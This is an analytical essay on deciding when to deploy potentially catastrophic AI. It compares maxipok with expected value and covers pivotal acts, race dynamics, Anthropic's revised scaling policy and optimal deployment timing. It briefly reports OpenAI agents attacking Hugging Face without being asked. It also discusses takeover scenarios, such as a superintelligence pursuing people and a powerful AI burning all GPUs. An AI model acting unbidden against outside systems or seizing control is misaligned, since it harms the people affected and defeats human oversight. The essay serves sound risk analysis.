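Under maxipok, these two figures lead to opposite choices in the four-outcome example. If the government will deploy unless it changes its mind, the expected value of the future is 38. Extinction would destroy all of that value, and the stagnant regime would destroy 28, or 74% of it. The regime therefore counts as a catastrophe if α is 50%, and the government should deploy, whereas it doesn't count as one if α is 90%, and the government should halt.

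Whether the regime counts as a catastrophe also depends on the starting point. If the government will halt unless it changes its mind, the current expected value is 18 and the regime would destroy 8 of it, or 44%, which isn't a catastrophe on either figure. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed, it compares outcomes with the most optimistic potential humanity could reach.

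### Yudkowsky's bar for a usable system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, set a much lower bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that he would accept an AGI built to carry out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than one billion people. He also wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", where alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

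This bar limits both the number of deaths and their probability, and any system within those limits is good enough to use, whereas maxipok requires people to choose the safest option. A system with a 45% chance of killing more than a billion people passes, as does one with a 10% chance, although Yudkowsky would regard the lower risk as "a nice luxury". Deployment in the four-outcome example narrowly fails because extinction alone has a probability of 50%.

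Yudkowsky used this bar to explain how little he was asking for, so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of what makes a future good. He said he didn't require an AI with exactly human values, or certainty that it wouldn't kill everyone. In his view, nearly all the difficulty lies in making an AI that is anything less than roughly certain to kill everybody, and anyone who managed that could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

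If he is right about this, it hardly matters whether the bar is at 50% or 5%. But if going from 50% to 5% would take another ten years of work, a 50% bar would let a developer take a nearly 50% risk with billions of lives when a more patient developer could have made the system much safer. People who agree completely about which outcomes are acceptable could still disagree about how safety research progresses, and so about where to set the bar.

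### Outcomes worse than extinction

If an outcome were acceptable whenever some people survived, the future of vast suffering would qualify. Bostrom's definition would normally exclude it as a flawed realization, but maxipok then treats it as no worse than extinction.

If the suffering is worth −1000 instead of −50, the expected value of deployment falls from 38 to −9.5, and the halt, still at 18, has the higher expected value. The probabilities haven't changed, so the best choice under maxipok stays the same, wherever the line lies between extinction and flourishing. The halt has the higher expected value once the suffering is worse than −450, the level at which one such future cancels out four and a half flourishing ones. People who think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness may find that weighting easy to accept.

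Maxipok can also rule out a worthwhile precaution. For example, a safeguard might turn every suffering outcome into extinction but also lower the chance of flourishing from 40% to 39%. The probabilities after deployment would be 39% flourishing, 5% stagnant survival and 56% extinction. The success probability falls by one percentage point under either line, so maxipok rules out the safeguard. Yet expected value rises from 38 to 39.5 if the suffering is worth −50, and from −9.5 to 39.5 if it is worth −1000. Bostrom himself accepted that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened, but maxipok cannot account for this.

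Moving the line down to extinction would not solve the problem. If every outcome at least as good as extinction were acceptable, the safeguard would raise deployment's probability of success from 95% to 100%, but an option certain to kill everyone would also score 100%. A rule with two lines could do better, for example by first excluding every option with more than a 1% chance of vast suffering and then applying maxipok to the rest. But someone would have to choose the 1% threshold, and the choice would depend on how bad the suffering would be.

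Requiring an existential catastrophe to do permanent damage can exclude some terrible outcomes. In a deliberately unrealistic example, Greaves imagined a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. This could destroy as much expected value as extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. But humanity's later prospects are undamaged, so it isn't one if the damage must be permanent. Greaves thought a permanence condition might still be useful because it keeps attention on the cases people really worry about.

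### Surviving this century and surviving for good

An acceptable outcome also needs a time horizon. A developer might aim to get humanity safely through this century, or to keep it safe for as long as civilization could possibly last. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which these two targets come apart. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is

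v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone can remove all of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for the century itself and a future worth v(1 − r)/r afterwards, for a total of v/r. Removing the risk raises the probability of receiving this total by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, whether the risk is 20% (0.2 × 5v) or 1% (0.01 × 100v). Removing a larger risk raises the chance of survival by more, but this is exactly offset by the lower value of the future it saves, since the same risk returns every century.

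The value of an action under maxipok depends heavily on how long humanity must survive for the outcome to count as acceptable. If humanity must survive this century, removing this century's 20% risk raises the probability of success from 80% to 100%. If it must survive forever, the probability is zero with or without the action, because a constant risk in later centuries makes eventual extinction certain.

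Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raised a related objection to Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives, which covers a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of one percentage point applies to the total risk over ten million centuries, so achieving it could require making every one of those centuries far safer than many researchers think this one is. A developer who makes only the present century safer cannot count the whole billion years as a benefit of that work.

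The gain can be much larger if humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when risk is high but will fall sharply if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad showed that a time of perils makes the gain much larger only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. The table shows the value of this reduction.

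| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad doubted that the risk will fall this far. He thought better institutions might reduce it, but not by nearly enough. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the total risk in the estimates he cites. He deliberately set aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. This omission matters a great deal here, because that argument may be a developer's main reason for deploying.

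Suppose deploying an AI system has a 50% chance of killing everyone this century but otherwise reduces the risk of extinction to 0.1% in every later century. If the system is never deployed, the risk stays at 20% per century. If the goal is to survive this century, maxipok rules out deployment, because the chance of survival is 50% with deployment and 80% without it. If the goal is to survive 100 centuries, maxipok requires deployment, because the chance is about 45% with deployment and one in five billion without it. If each century survived has value v, deployment also has the higher expected value, at 500v compared with 4v. The comparison leaves out the option of deploying later, when the system might be safer, and it assumes that success would reduce the risk permanently.

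Critics of Thorstad have mostly attacked the assumption of constant risk. One reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that extinction requires everyone to die, so it should be harder to cause as the population grows. A disaster that could kill 10¹⁰ people might leave survivors in a population of 10²⁰. This argument is more persuasive for disasters that strike separate places independently than for a hostile superintelligence, which could pursue people from one settlement to the next.

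*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum reply, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. A constant 20% risk makes that probability practically zero, so people who agree with Beckstead should give some weight to other models. For example, someone might be 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% and 10% confident that it will fall to 0.1% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 16v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times its value under constant risk. Almost all of that value comes from the less likely model.

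### Uncertain cut-offs

A government that isn't sure where the line should be could choose the option most likely to meet the correct standard. In the four-outcome example, let c be its confidence that stagnant survival is acceptable. The halt meets the standard with probability 10% + 80% × c and deployment with probability 40% + 5% × c, so the halt is better if c is above 40%. The same threshold applied earlier to the regime's chance of giving way to flourishing, because both kinds of uncertainty make stagnant survival count as a fraction of a success.

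Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) proved in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that maximizing the probability of meeting a random cut-off is a form of expected utility maximization. Expected utility works like expected value, except that one first converts each outcome's value x into a utility U(x), which need not rise in proportion to x. Here U(x) is the probability that the cut-off is no higher than x, so an outcome worth x meets it with that probability. An option's overall chance of success is the average of U(x) over its possible outcomes, which is its expected utility.

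The result also works in reverse. If a utility function is bounded, continuous, and never falls as outcomes improve, one can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and treat it as the distribution of an uncertain cut-off. Maximizing expected utility is then mathematically the same as maximizing the probability of meeting that cut-off. Maxipok with a known cut-off is the limiting case in which utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

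If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an outcome worth 100 always meets it, an outcome worth 10 meets it 10% of the time, and extinction never does. The halt has an 18% chance of success, which matches its expected value of 18. Deployment has a 40.5% chance of success but an expected value of 38, because the suffering outcome is worth less than 0 but counts as 0 when calculating the chance of success.

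Spreading the cut-off evenly from −50 to 100 corrects this. Deployment then succeeds with probability (38 + 50)/150, or about 59%, and the halt with probability (18 + 50)/150, or about 45%. But this gives weight to cut-offs such as −30, under which some futures worse than extinction would be acceptable. If the suffering were worth −1000, most of the range would consist of such cut-offs. The mathematics still works, but probably no one is uncertain in this way about what is acceptable. Expected value is therefore easier to interpret as maxipok with an uncertain cut-off when no outcome is worse than extinction.

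The result also allows the cut-off to be spread unevenly. Someone who thinks low standards are more likely to be correct will give stagnant survival more than a 10% chance of being acceptable, and will prefer the halt if that chance exceeds 40%. Castagnoli and Li Calzi pointed out that when lower cut-offs are more likely throughout the range, the person behaves exactly like someone who is risk-averse in the economist's sense.

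The equivalence also requires the cut-off to be independent of the option chosen. This could fail if deploying a powerful AI changed people's standards. Having seen what was possible, they might regard a merely comfortable future as a failure, although they would have accepted the same future after a halt. The same outcome would then have a different chance of success under each option, so a single utility function could not represent the chance of meeting the target. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (2006), Castagnoli and LiCalzi treated rules based on beating a benchmark as the general family and expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark is independent of what one chooses.

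## Deploying a dangerous system when waiting seems hopeless

Under maxipok, a developer should deploy a system whenever deploying is more likely to succeed than waiting. The required probability of success therefore falls as the default risk (the probability of catastrophe if the developer does not deploy) rises. If the default risk is 20%, waiting succeeds 80% of the time, so deployment has to succeed more often than that. If the default risk is 98%, deployment only has to succeed more than 2% of the time.

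When the default risk is very high, small disagreements about it can greatly change the chance of success a system needs to justify deploying it. Two advisers who put the default risk at 90% and 98% would both call the situation desperate, but the first would demand more than a 10% chance of success, while the second would accept 3%. A system with a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe would satisfy only the more pessimistic adviser.

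A fixed limit on risk can rule out every option. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out our species. That limit rules out the dangerous system, but it also rules out waiting if waiting is nearly as dangerous, so it gives no guidance for choosing between them.

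"Waiting" covers everything useful the developer could do without deploying, such as safety research, warning governments and negotiating with rivals. Anyone who assumes the developer would sit idle will overestimate the default risk, and will then accept too much risk from deployment.

### The pivotal-act argument

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set out most of what someone would need to justify deploying at such poor odds. The argument has four premises:

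- Catastrophe is almost certain by default, because sooner or later someone will build an AI that kills everyone.
- One decisive act could end the danger by preventing anyone else from building such an AI.
- Only a powerful AI could carry out the act, and its makers would have to use it before they could verify that it was safe.
- No other option has a better chance of success.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that anyone should deploy, because he thought an AI built with current methods and powerful enough for the act would almost certainly kill everyone. But a developer who is a little more hopeful about its own system could use the four premises to justify releasing it.

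One way to test the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain is to list the ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI is built, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so one can estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

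Cappelen and colleagues use this method mainly against optimists, but it also shows how sure a pessimist must be that each route will fail. For the default risk to be 98%, the four routes must have an average failure rate of about 99.5%. If each had a 10% chance of working after the others had failed, the risk would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Waiting would then succeed about a third of the time, and a 5% chance of success would be far too low to justify deploying a system.

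A pessimist can reply that the routes fail for the same reasons. For example, the competition that prevents a ban also leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. This is a good reason to lower the estimates for the later routes. Also, a ban that never ended would count as survival for Cappelen and colleagues but as permanent stagnation for Bostrom. The chance of an OK outcome is therefore somewhat lower than the chance of survival. Still, a figure of 98% requires near-certainty about several different questions, including political ones that AI experts have no special ability to answer.

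The reasons for pessimism may also count against deployment. If catastrophe is nearly certain because nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, then the developer doesn't know how to control its own. A developer that considers waiting hopeless but gives deployment better odds needs some reason to think its system is safer than the ones its rivals will build.

Yudkowsky's example of a decisive act was to burn all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI systems. He argued that this would stop a rival from destroying the world six months later, whereas gentler uses of AI, such as improving public debate, would not. But manufacturers could make more chips, so the act would also have to prevent that, or delay it long enough for people to find a lasting solution.

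Deployment therefore succeeds only if each event in a chain happens. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of doing what its makers ask, the act then has a 50% chance of stopping every rival, and people then have a 25% chance of making the result last. The probability of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%. A developer who considers only whether the AI will obey would estimate 40%, which is eight times too high.

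Yudkowsky argued that a dangerous AI is needed because there are no "pivotal weak acts". In his view, an AI that is safe only because it is too weak to do much harm would also be too weak to prevent every other AGI project from succeeding. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agreed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, but concluded that if any single actor would need such dangerous power to change humanity's course alone, perhaps no single actor should try.

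Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each contribute part of the change. He imagined an "AI immune system" with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts. Critch thought the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, though he didn't claim that humanity would manage it.

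In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Another reader asked whether the network would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there.

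These are serious problems for the immune system, but they do less to weaken the case for a pivotal process. Someone pessimistic enough to accept deployment with a 5% chance of success should prefer any alternative with a better chance, even if that alternative will probably fail too.

Critch also objected to planning a pivotal act at all. A laboratory known to be planning one would frighten other laboratories, which might then race to carry out their own. The laboratory would also need staff willing to break property laws and violate national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably worry about what else they were willing to do.

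This objection concerns a choice made long before deployment. Suppose waiting would have a 10% chance of success if the laboratory never planned a pivotal act, but planning one starts a race that cuts that chance to 2%. If deploying has a 5% chance of success, it is the better choice on the final day, and the laboratory will seem to have been right to plan for it. But if the laboratory had never made the plan, it could have waited with a 10% chance of success, twice what it gets by deploying.

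### A 5% chance against a 2% chance

Suppose the developer has considered all this and still believes that deploying has a 5% chance of success and waiting has a 2% chance. Maxipok then requires deployment. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, deployment also has the higher expected value, at 0.05 compared with 0.02.

Expected value favors waiting if its successes are more than 2.5 times as good as those of deployment (0.05/0.02). For example, if a successful deployment left one company permanently in charge, expected value would favor waiting only if that future were worth less than 0.4 times as much as a success from waiting.

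Expected value can also favor waiting if failed deployment is worse than extinction. Suppose it is worth −5% of a good future, while failed waiting is worth 0. The expected value of deployment is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−0.05) = 0.0025,

which is only an eighth of the 0.02 from waiting. Deployment fails 19 times out of 20, so even a fairly small average harm from failure cancels most of the benefit. An average of −5% doesn't require every failure to be terrible. It could mean that one failure in 20 is as bad as a good future is good, and that the rest are no worse than extinction. The two options are equal when failed deployment is worth about −3.2%.

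This result depends on failure being less harmful after waiting than after deployment. In the pivotal-act argument, waiting usually fails because someone else releases a dangerous AI, and that AI could be just as harmful. If failed waiting is also worth −5%, the expected value of waiting is 0.02 − 0.049 = −0.029, and deployment is better again. A developer who wants to reject deployment on these grounds must explain why its own failures would be worse than other people's. An AI with roughly human values might keep people alive in terrible conditions, while an AI indifferent to people would kill them. But this is speculative, and better safety work could equally make failures less harmful.

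### Doubt about the pessimistic estimate

So far, the developer has treated 5% and 2% as settled. Now suppose it has only 80% confidence in the model that produced them. It gives the other 20% to a more hopeful model, in which safety research is making good progress and rivals are less reckless. In that model, waiting succeeds 50% of the time and deploying succeeds 30% of the time, because deployment cuts the research short. The overall success probabilities are

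waiting: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116

deploying: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

Waiting is now better under maxipok, even though the developer still thinks the pessimistic model is probably right. If all successes are equally good and all failures are worth 0, waiting also has the higher expected value. The table shows how the better choice depends on the developer's confidence in the hopeful model.

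| Confidence in the hopeful model | Waiting succeeds | Deploying succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 26% | 17.5% |

Waiting becomes the better option once the hopeful model has about a 13% chance of being right. This threshold is low because waiting lowers the chance of an acceptable outcome by only three percentage points if the pessimistic model is right, while deploying lowers it by 20 if the hopeful model is right. Someone who considers only the most likely scenario will overlook the one in which the choice matters most.

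The developer shouldn't adjust a default risk of 98% for such doubts if the figure already accounts for them. But people often report the risk under their main model alone. In the example, the default risk is 98% under the developer's preferred model but 88.4% overall. For the overall risk to be 98%, the developer could assign a probability of no more than 4% to any model in which waiting succeeds half the time.

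Doubt can also favor deployment. Suppose the 20% goes to a model in which the developer's system is already fairly safe, so that deploying succeeds 60% of the time and waiting still succeeds 50% of the time. Deployment then has a 16% chance of success overall, compared with 11.6% for waiting. Doubting that the developer's own system is dangerous tends to favor deployment, while doubting that rivals are as dangerous as assumed tends to favor waiting.

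A developer who wants to deploy can easily overestimate both the danger of waiting and the safety of its own system. Price discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned that the weather was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected to a delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

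A much smaller error could reverse the decision here. If the true chances of an acceptable outcome were 4% for deploying and 6% for waiting, overestimating the first by one point and underestimating the second by four would make deploying look better, at 5% against 2%. The developer would have no previous launches to check its estimates against, and nobody could correct them after a disaster.

Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He infers that people who dismiss warnings of catastrophe should bear a heavier burden of proof than those who give them. This doesn't settle whether to deploy or wait, because supporters of deployment are also warning of a catastrophe, one they expect if the developer waits. It would be unwise to let the developer alone judge how likely either catastrophe is, since it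 has a commercial interest in both estimates.

The same concern applies to claims that the United States must race because China will otherwise win. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology executives promoted this story, and it serves their interests. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War". The executives may still be right about China, but policymakers should also get estimates from people who don't share those interests.

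### Several developers making the same comparison

Other developers will probably face the same choice. Suppose waiting is better, and ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to deploy. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. The developers would probably share some evidence and mistakes, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, a developer that favors deployment when nine similar developers do not should take their restraint as evidence that it is mistaken.

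Developers can also make waiting hopeless for one another. Suppose there are two companies, and waiting has a 50% chance of success if both hold back. Each company thinks that its own system has a 5% chance of success and that its rival's has a 2% chance. If a company thinks its rival will deploy with probability x, waiting has a success probability of

0.02x + 0.5(1 − x).

This is greater than 5% unless x is above about 94%. Either company should therefore hold back unless it is almost certain that the other will go ahead. But if both are certain, both will deploy. Each will have been right about the other, and together they will have exchanged a 50% chance of success for one of at most 5%. (If each company is wrong to think its own system safer, the chance could be only 2%.)

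It would therefore help if each company could verify that the other was holding back. The followers' dependence on the leader might also matter. The essay *America First* suggests that if laboratories outside the United States depend on the public capabilities of American models, restraint by the American companies would slow everyone down. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American work. If the dependence were strong, a leading American developer would face a lower default risk than if its rivals continued at the same speed whatever it did.

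A choice between deploying and waiting can leave out a third option, which is to seek an agreement to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to use their talks in September 2026 to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. Suppose deployment has a 5% chance of success, and an agreement would raise the chance that waiting succeeds from 2% to 30%. Seeking an agreement would then be better than deploying if the negotiators had more than about an 11% chance of reaching one, provided that the attempt did not make matters worse.

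### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main claim is that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, even if a careful company built it.

They put the probability of success close to zero both for deploying and for holding back while others continue, so the difference between careful and careless developers is too small to matter. Only an effective ban has a substantial chance of success, so maxipok favors trying to get one. Maximizing expected value does too, unless failed attempts at a ban would be unusually harmful. When catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain, a system needs a lower chance of success to justify deployment, but Yudkowsky thinks the developer's own system would still fall short.

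Cappelen and colleagues explain why a ban would be difficult. People would have to agree that AI threatens their survival, and even then many companies and governments would have strong incentives to continue. No participant can stop the race alone. A ban on systems more powerful than today's would also need a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, and it would have to last thousands of years to give the protection they have in mind. However, governments might be able to monitor the specialized chips used to train large AI models, because these chips are scarce and very hard to manufacture.

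These obstacles matter more to someone who thinks deployment has a good chance of success. Someone who gives deployment a 5% chance should still prefer a campaign for a ban that has a 10% chance. But a ban that merely delays AI counts as a success only if humanity reaches an OK outcome after it ends.

### The claim that someone less careful will do it

Developers usually argue that if they held back, less careful people would take their place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that holding back entirely would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that moving too fast would be reckless.

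The worry about authoritarian powers could concern P or K. If they are more likely to lose control of AI, their lead reduces P. If they would keep control and use it to oppress people, their lead reduces K, unless the oppression is permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. This is a natural argument for someone maximizing expected value, but someone following maxipok could use it only to the extent that the wrong rules would make an existential catastrophe more likely.

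Anthropic made a related argument when it revised its own safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

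Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

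The old policy set a limit on the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever other companies did. The new reasoning compares the total risk if Anthropic pauses with the total risk if it continues, much as maxipok does. But Anthropic also says that its published risk reports will explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is closer to maximizing expected value. A benefit such as a new medicine could help justify a release under that test, but would matter under maxipok only if it affected the chance of catastrophe.

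The argument against a company pausing alone is weakest when that company has a long lead. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can pause for six months and still be first, whereas with a one-week lead the same pause would put it behind. So a company that uses this argument should say how large its lead is and how long it could pause without losing it. Anthropic did keep some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Such commitments could help in the two-company example, where each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

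Trust is harder to establish after a company has changed its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. He praised the company for being open about the change but thought it had broken promises that people relied on and made coordination harder between laboratories and with governments. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have said so. These criticisms matter even to someone who accepts the new reasoning, because rivals who trust Anthropic less have more reason to deploy first.

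### Slowing down without stopping

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the leading companies should slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the internet.

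Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. The proposals add an option to the comparison, in which several companies slow down together and can check that the others are doing so. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

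However, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An agreement to slow down was uncertain. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

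Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a fair warning against treating figures such as 5% and 2% as fixed, since developers can try to improve both. But when developers have to decide, they must still compare the best available way to deploy with the best available way to wait.

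In the same essay, Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also said he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This leaves open the hardest case, in which a developer believes that a safe outcome is possible but very unlikely. A developer with a 5% chance of success should stop under a fixed safety standard, but under maxipok it should continue if stopping has only a 2% chance.

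On the same day, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had postponed a model's public release and limited employees' use of it while the company strengthened its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, instead described a delay of six weeks or more in training the next model. Both reported that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

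Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Nolan noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. A leading company can evidently bear a short delay without its rivals agreeing to one. But six weeks is far too short to show what would happen if the company stopped for a year.

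Amodei believes that Anthropic can pull the industry toward better practices by competing at the front, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take more interest in it. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. This is a poor trade if, as he believes, even the best practices are badly inadequate.

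A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would succeed 20% of the time. Its rivals have a 70% chance of being first, and their systems would succeed 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 9.5%. If the company withdrew and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to 5%, and the claim that someone less careful will take its place would be a good reason to stay. But if its withdrawal slowed the race enough for the rivals to succeed more than 9.5% of the time, it should withdraw. If its presence made the rivals more careful, as Amodei expects, the case for staying would be stronger than in this example.

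## How long to wait before deploying

A developer that decides not to deploy today will face the same decision next month and next year, and waiting six weeks is very different from waiting 50 years. A longer wait gives researchers more time to make the system safe, but it also exposes humanity for longer to other threats to its survival, including the systems that rivals are building.

A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A transition risk comes from the step that ends the situation, and people face it only once. Deploying a superintelligence that could prevent wars and pandemics would replace state risks with a transition risk. A geoengineering project that could end dangerous warming but might cause its own disaster would do the same.

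### Binder's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that describes this trade-off with two rates. Let μ be the background hazard, the chance per year that humanity goes extinct while it waits. Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives until year t, and x(t) the probability that deploying the system in year t would kill everyone. Binder assumes that a safe system would let humanity achieve its full potential, that an unsafe one would cause extinction, and that the only goal is to reach the good outcome. Deploying in year t therefore succeeds with probability

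P(t) = S(t)(1 − x(t)).

The best date is the one with the highest P, so the model applies maxipok to timing.

Suppose safety research makes x fall at a rate λ of 10% a year, so that the risk drops by about a tenth each year. If humanity has survived so far, waiting a little longer raises the chance of success at a rate of λx, because the system gets safer. It also lowers the chance at a rate of μ(1 − x), because something else might destroy humanity before it can use a system that would have worked. The developer should wait while the gain is larger than the loss, and deploy when the two are equal:

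λx = μ(1 − x), or x = μ/(μ + λ).

The table shows the results for a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, with λ at 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Deploy once x is no higher than | Length of wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 5% | 33% | 4 years | 54% |
| 30% | 75% | None | 50% |

Even if the default risk of catastrophe is 98%, when a developer should deploy depends on how quickly that risk accumulates. If the risk is 30% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 98% after 13 years, and the developer should accept a deployment risk of up to 75%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, reaching 98% takes about 3,900 years, and the developer should wait until the deployment risk is down to 1%. Someone who calls waiting hopeless should therefore also say how soon they expect the catastrophe.

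The formula compares deploying now with deploying slightly later, so it can miss a large improvement further off. Suppose the deployment risk will stay at 50% for ten years and then drop to 5% after a research breakthrough. If the background risk is 1% a year, waiting all ten years raises the chance of success from 50% to 86%. Under the formula, deploying now still looks better, because waiting one more year adds background risk without making the system any safer.

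### Systems that never become safe

Binder's most surprising result is that humanity should eventually deploy the system, however dangerous it is, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level. Waiting forever would then make extinction certain, so even a small chance of success is better. If nobody can make the system any safer, delay has no benefit, and the best choice in the model is to deploy immediately, even if the system has a 99% chance of killing everyone and the background risk is only 0.1% a year.

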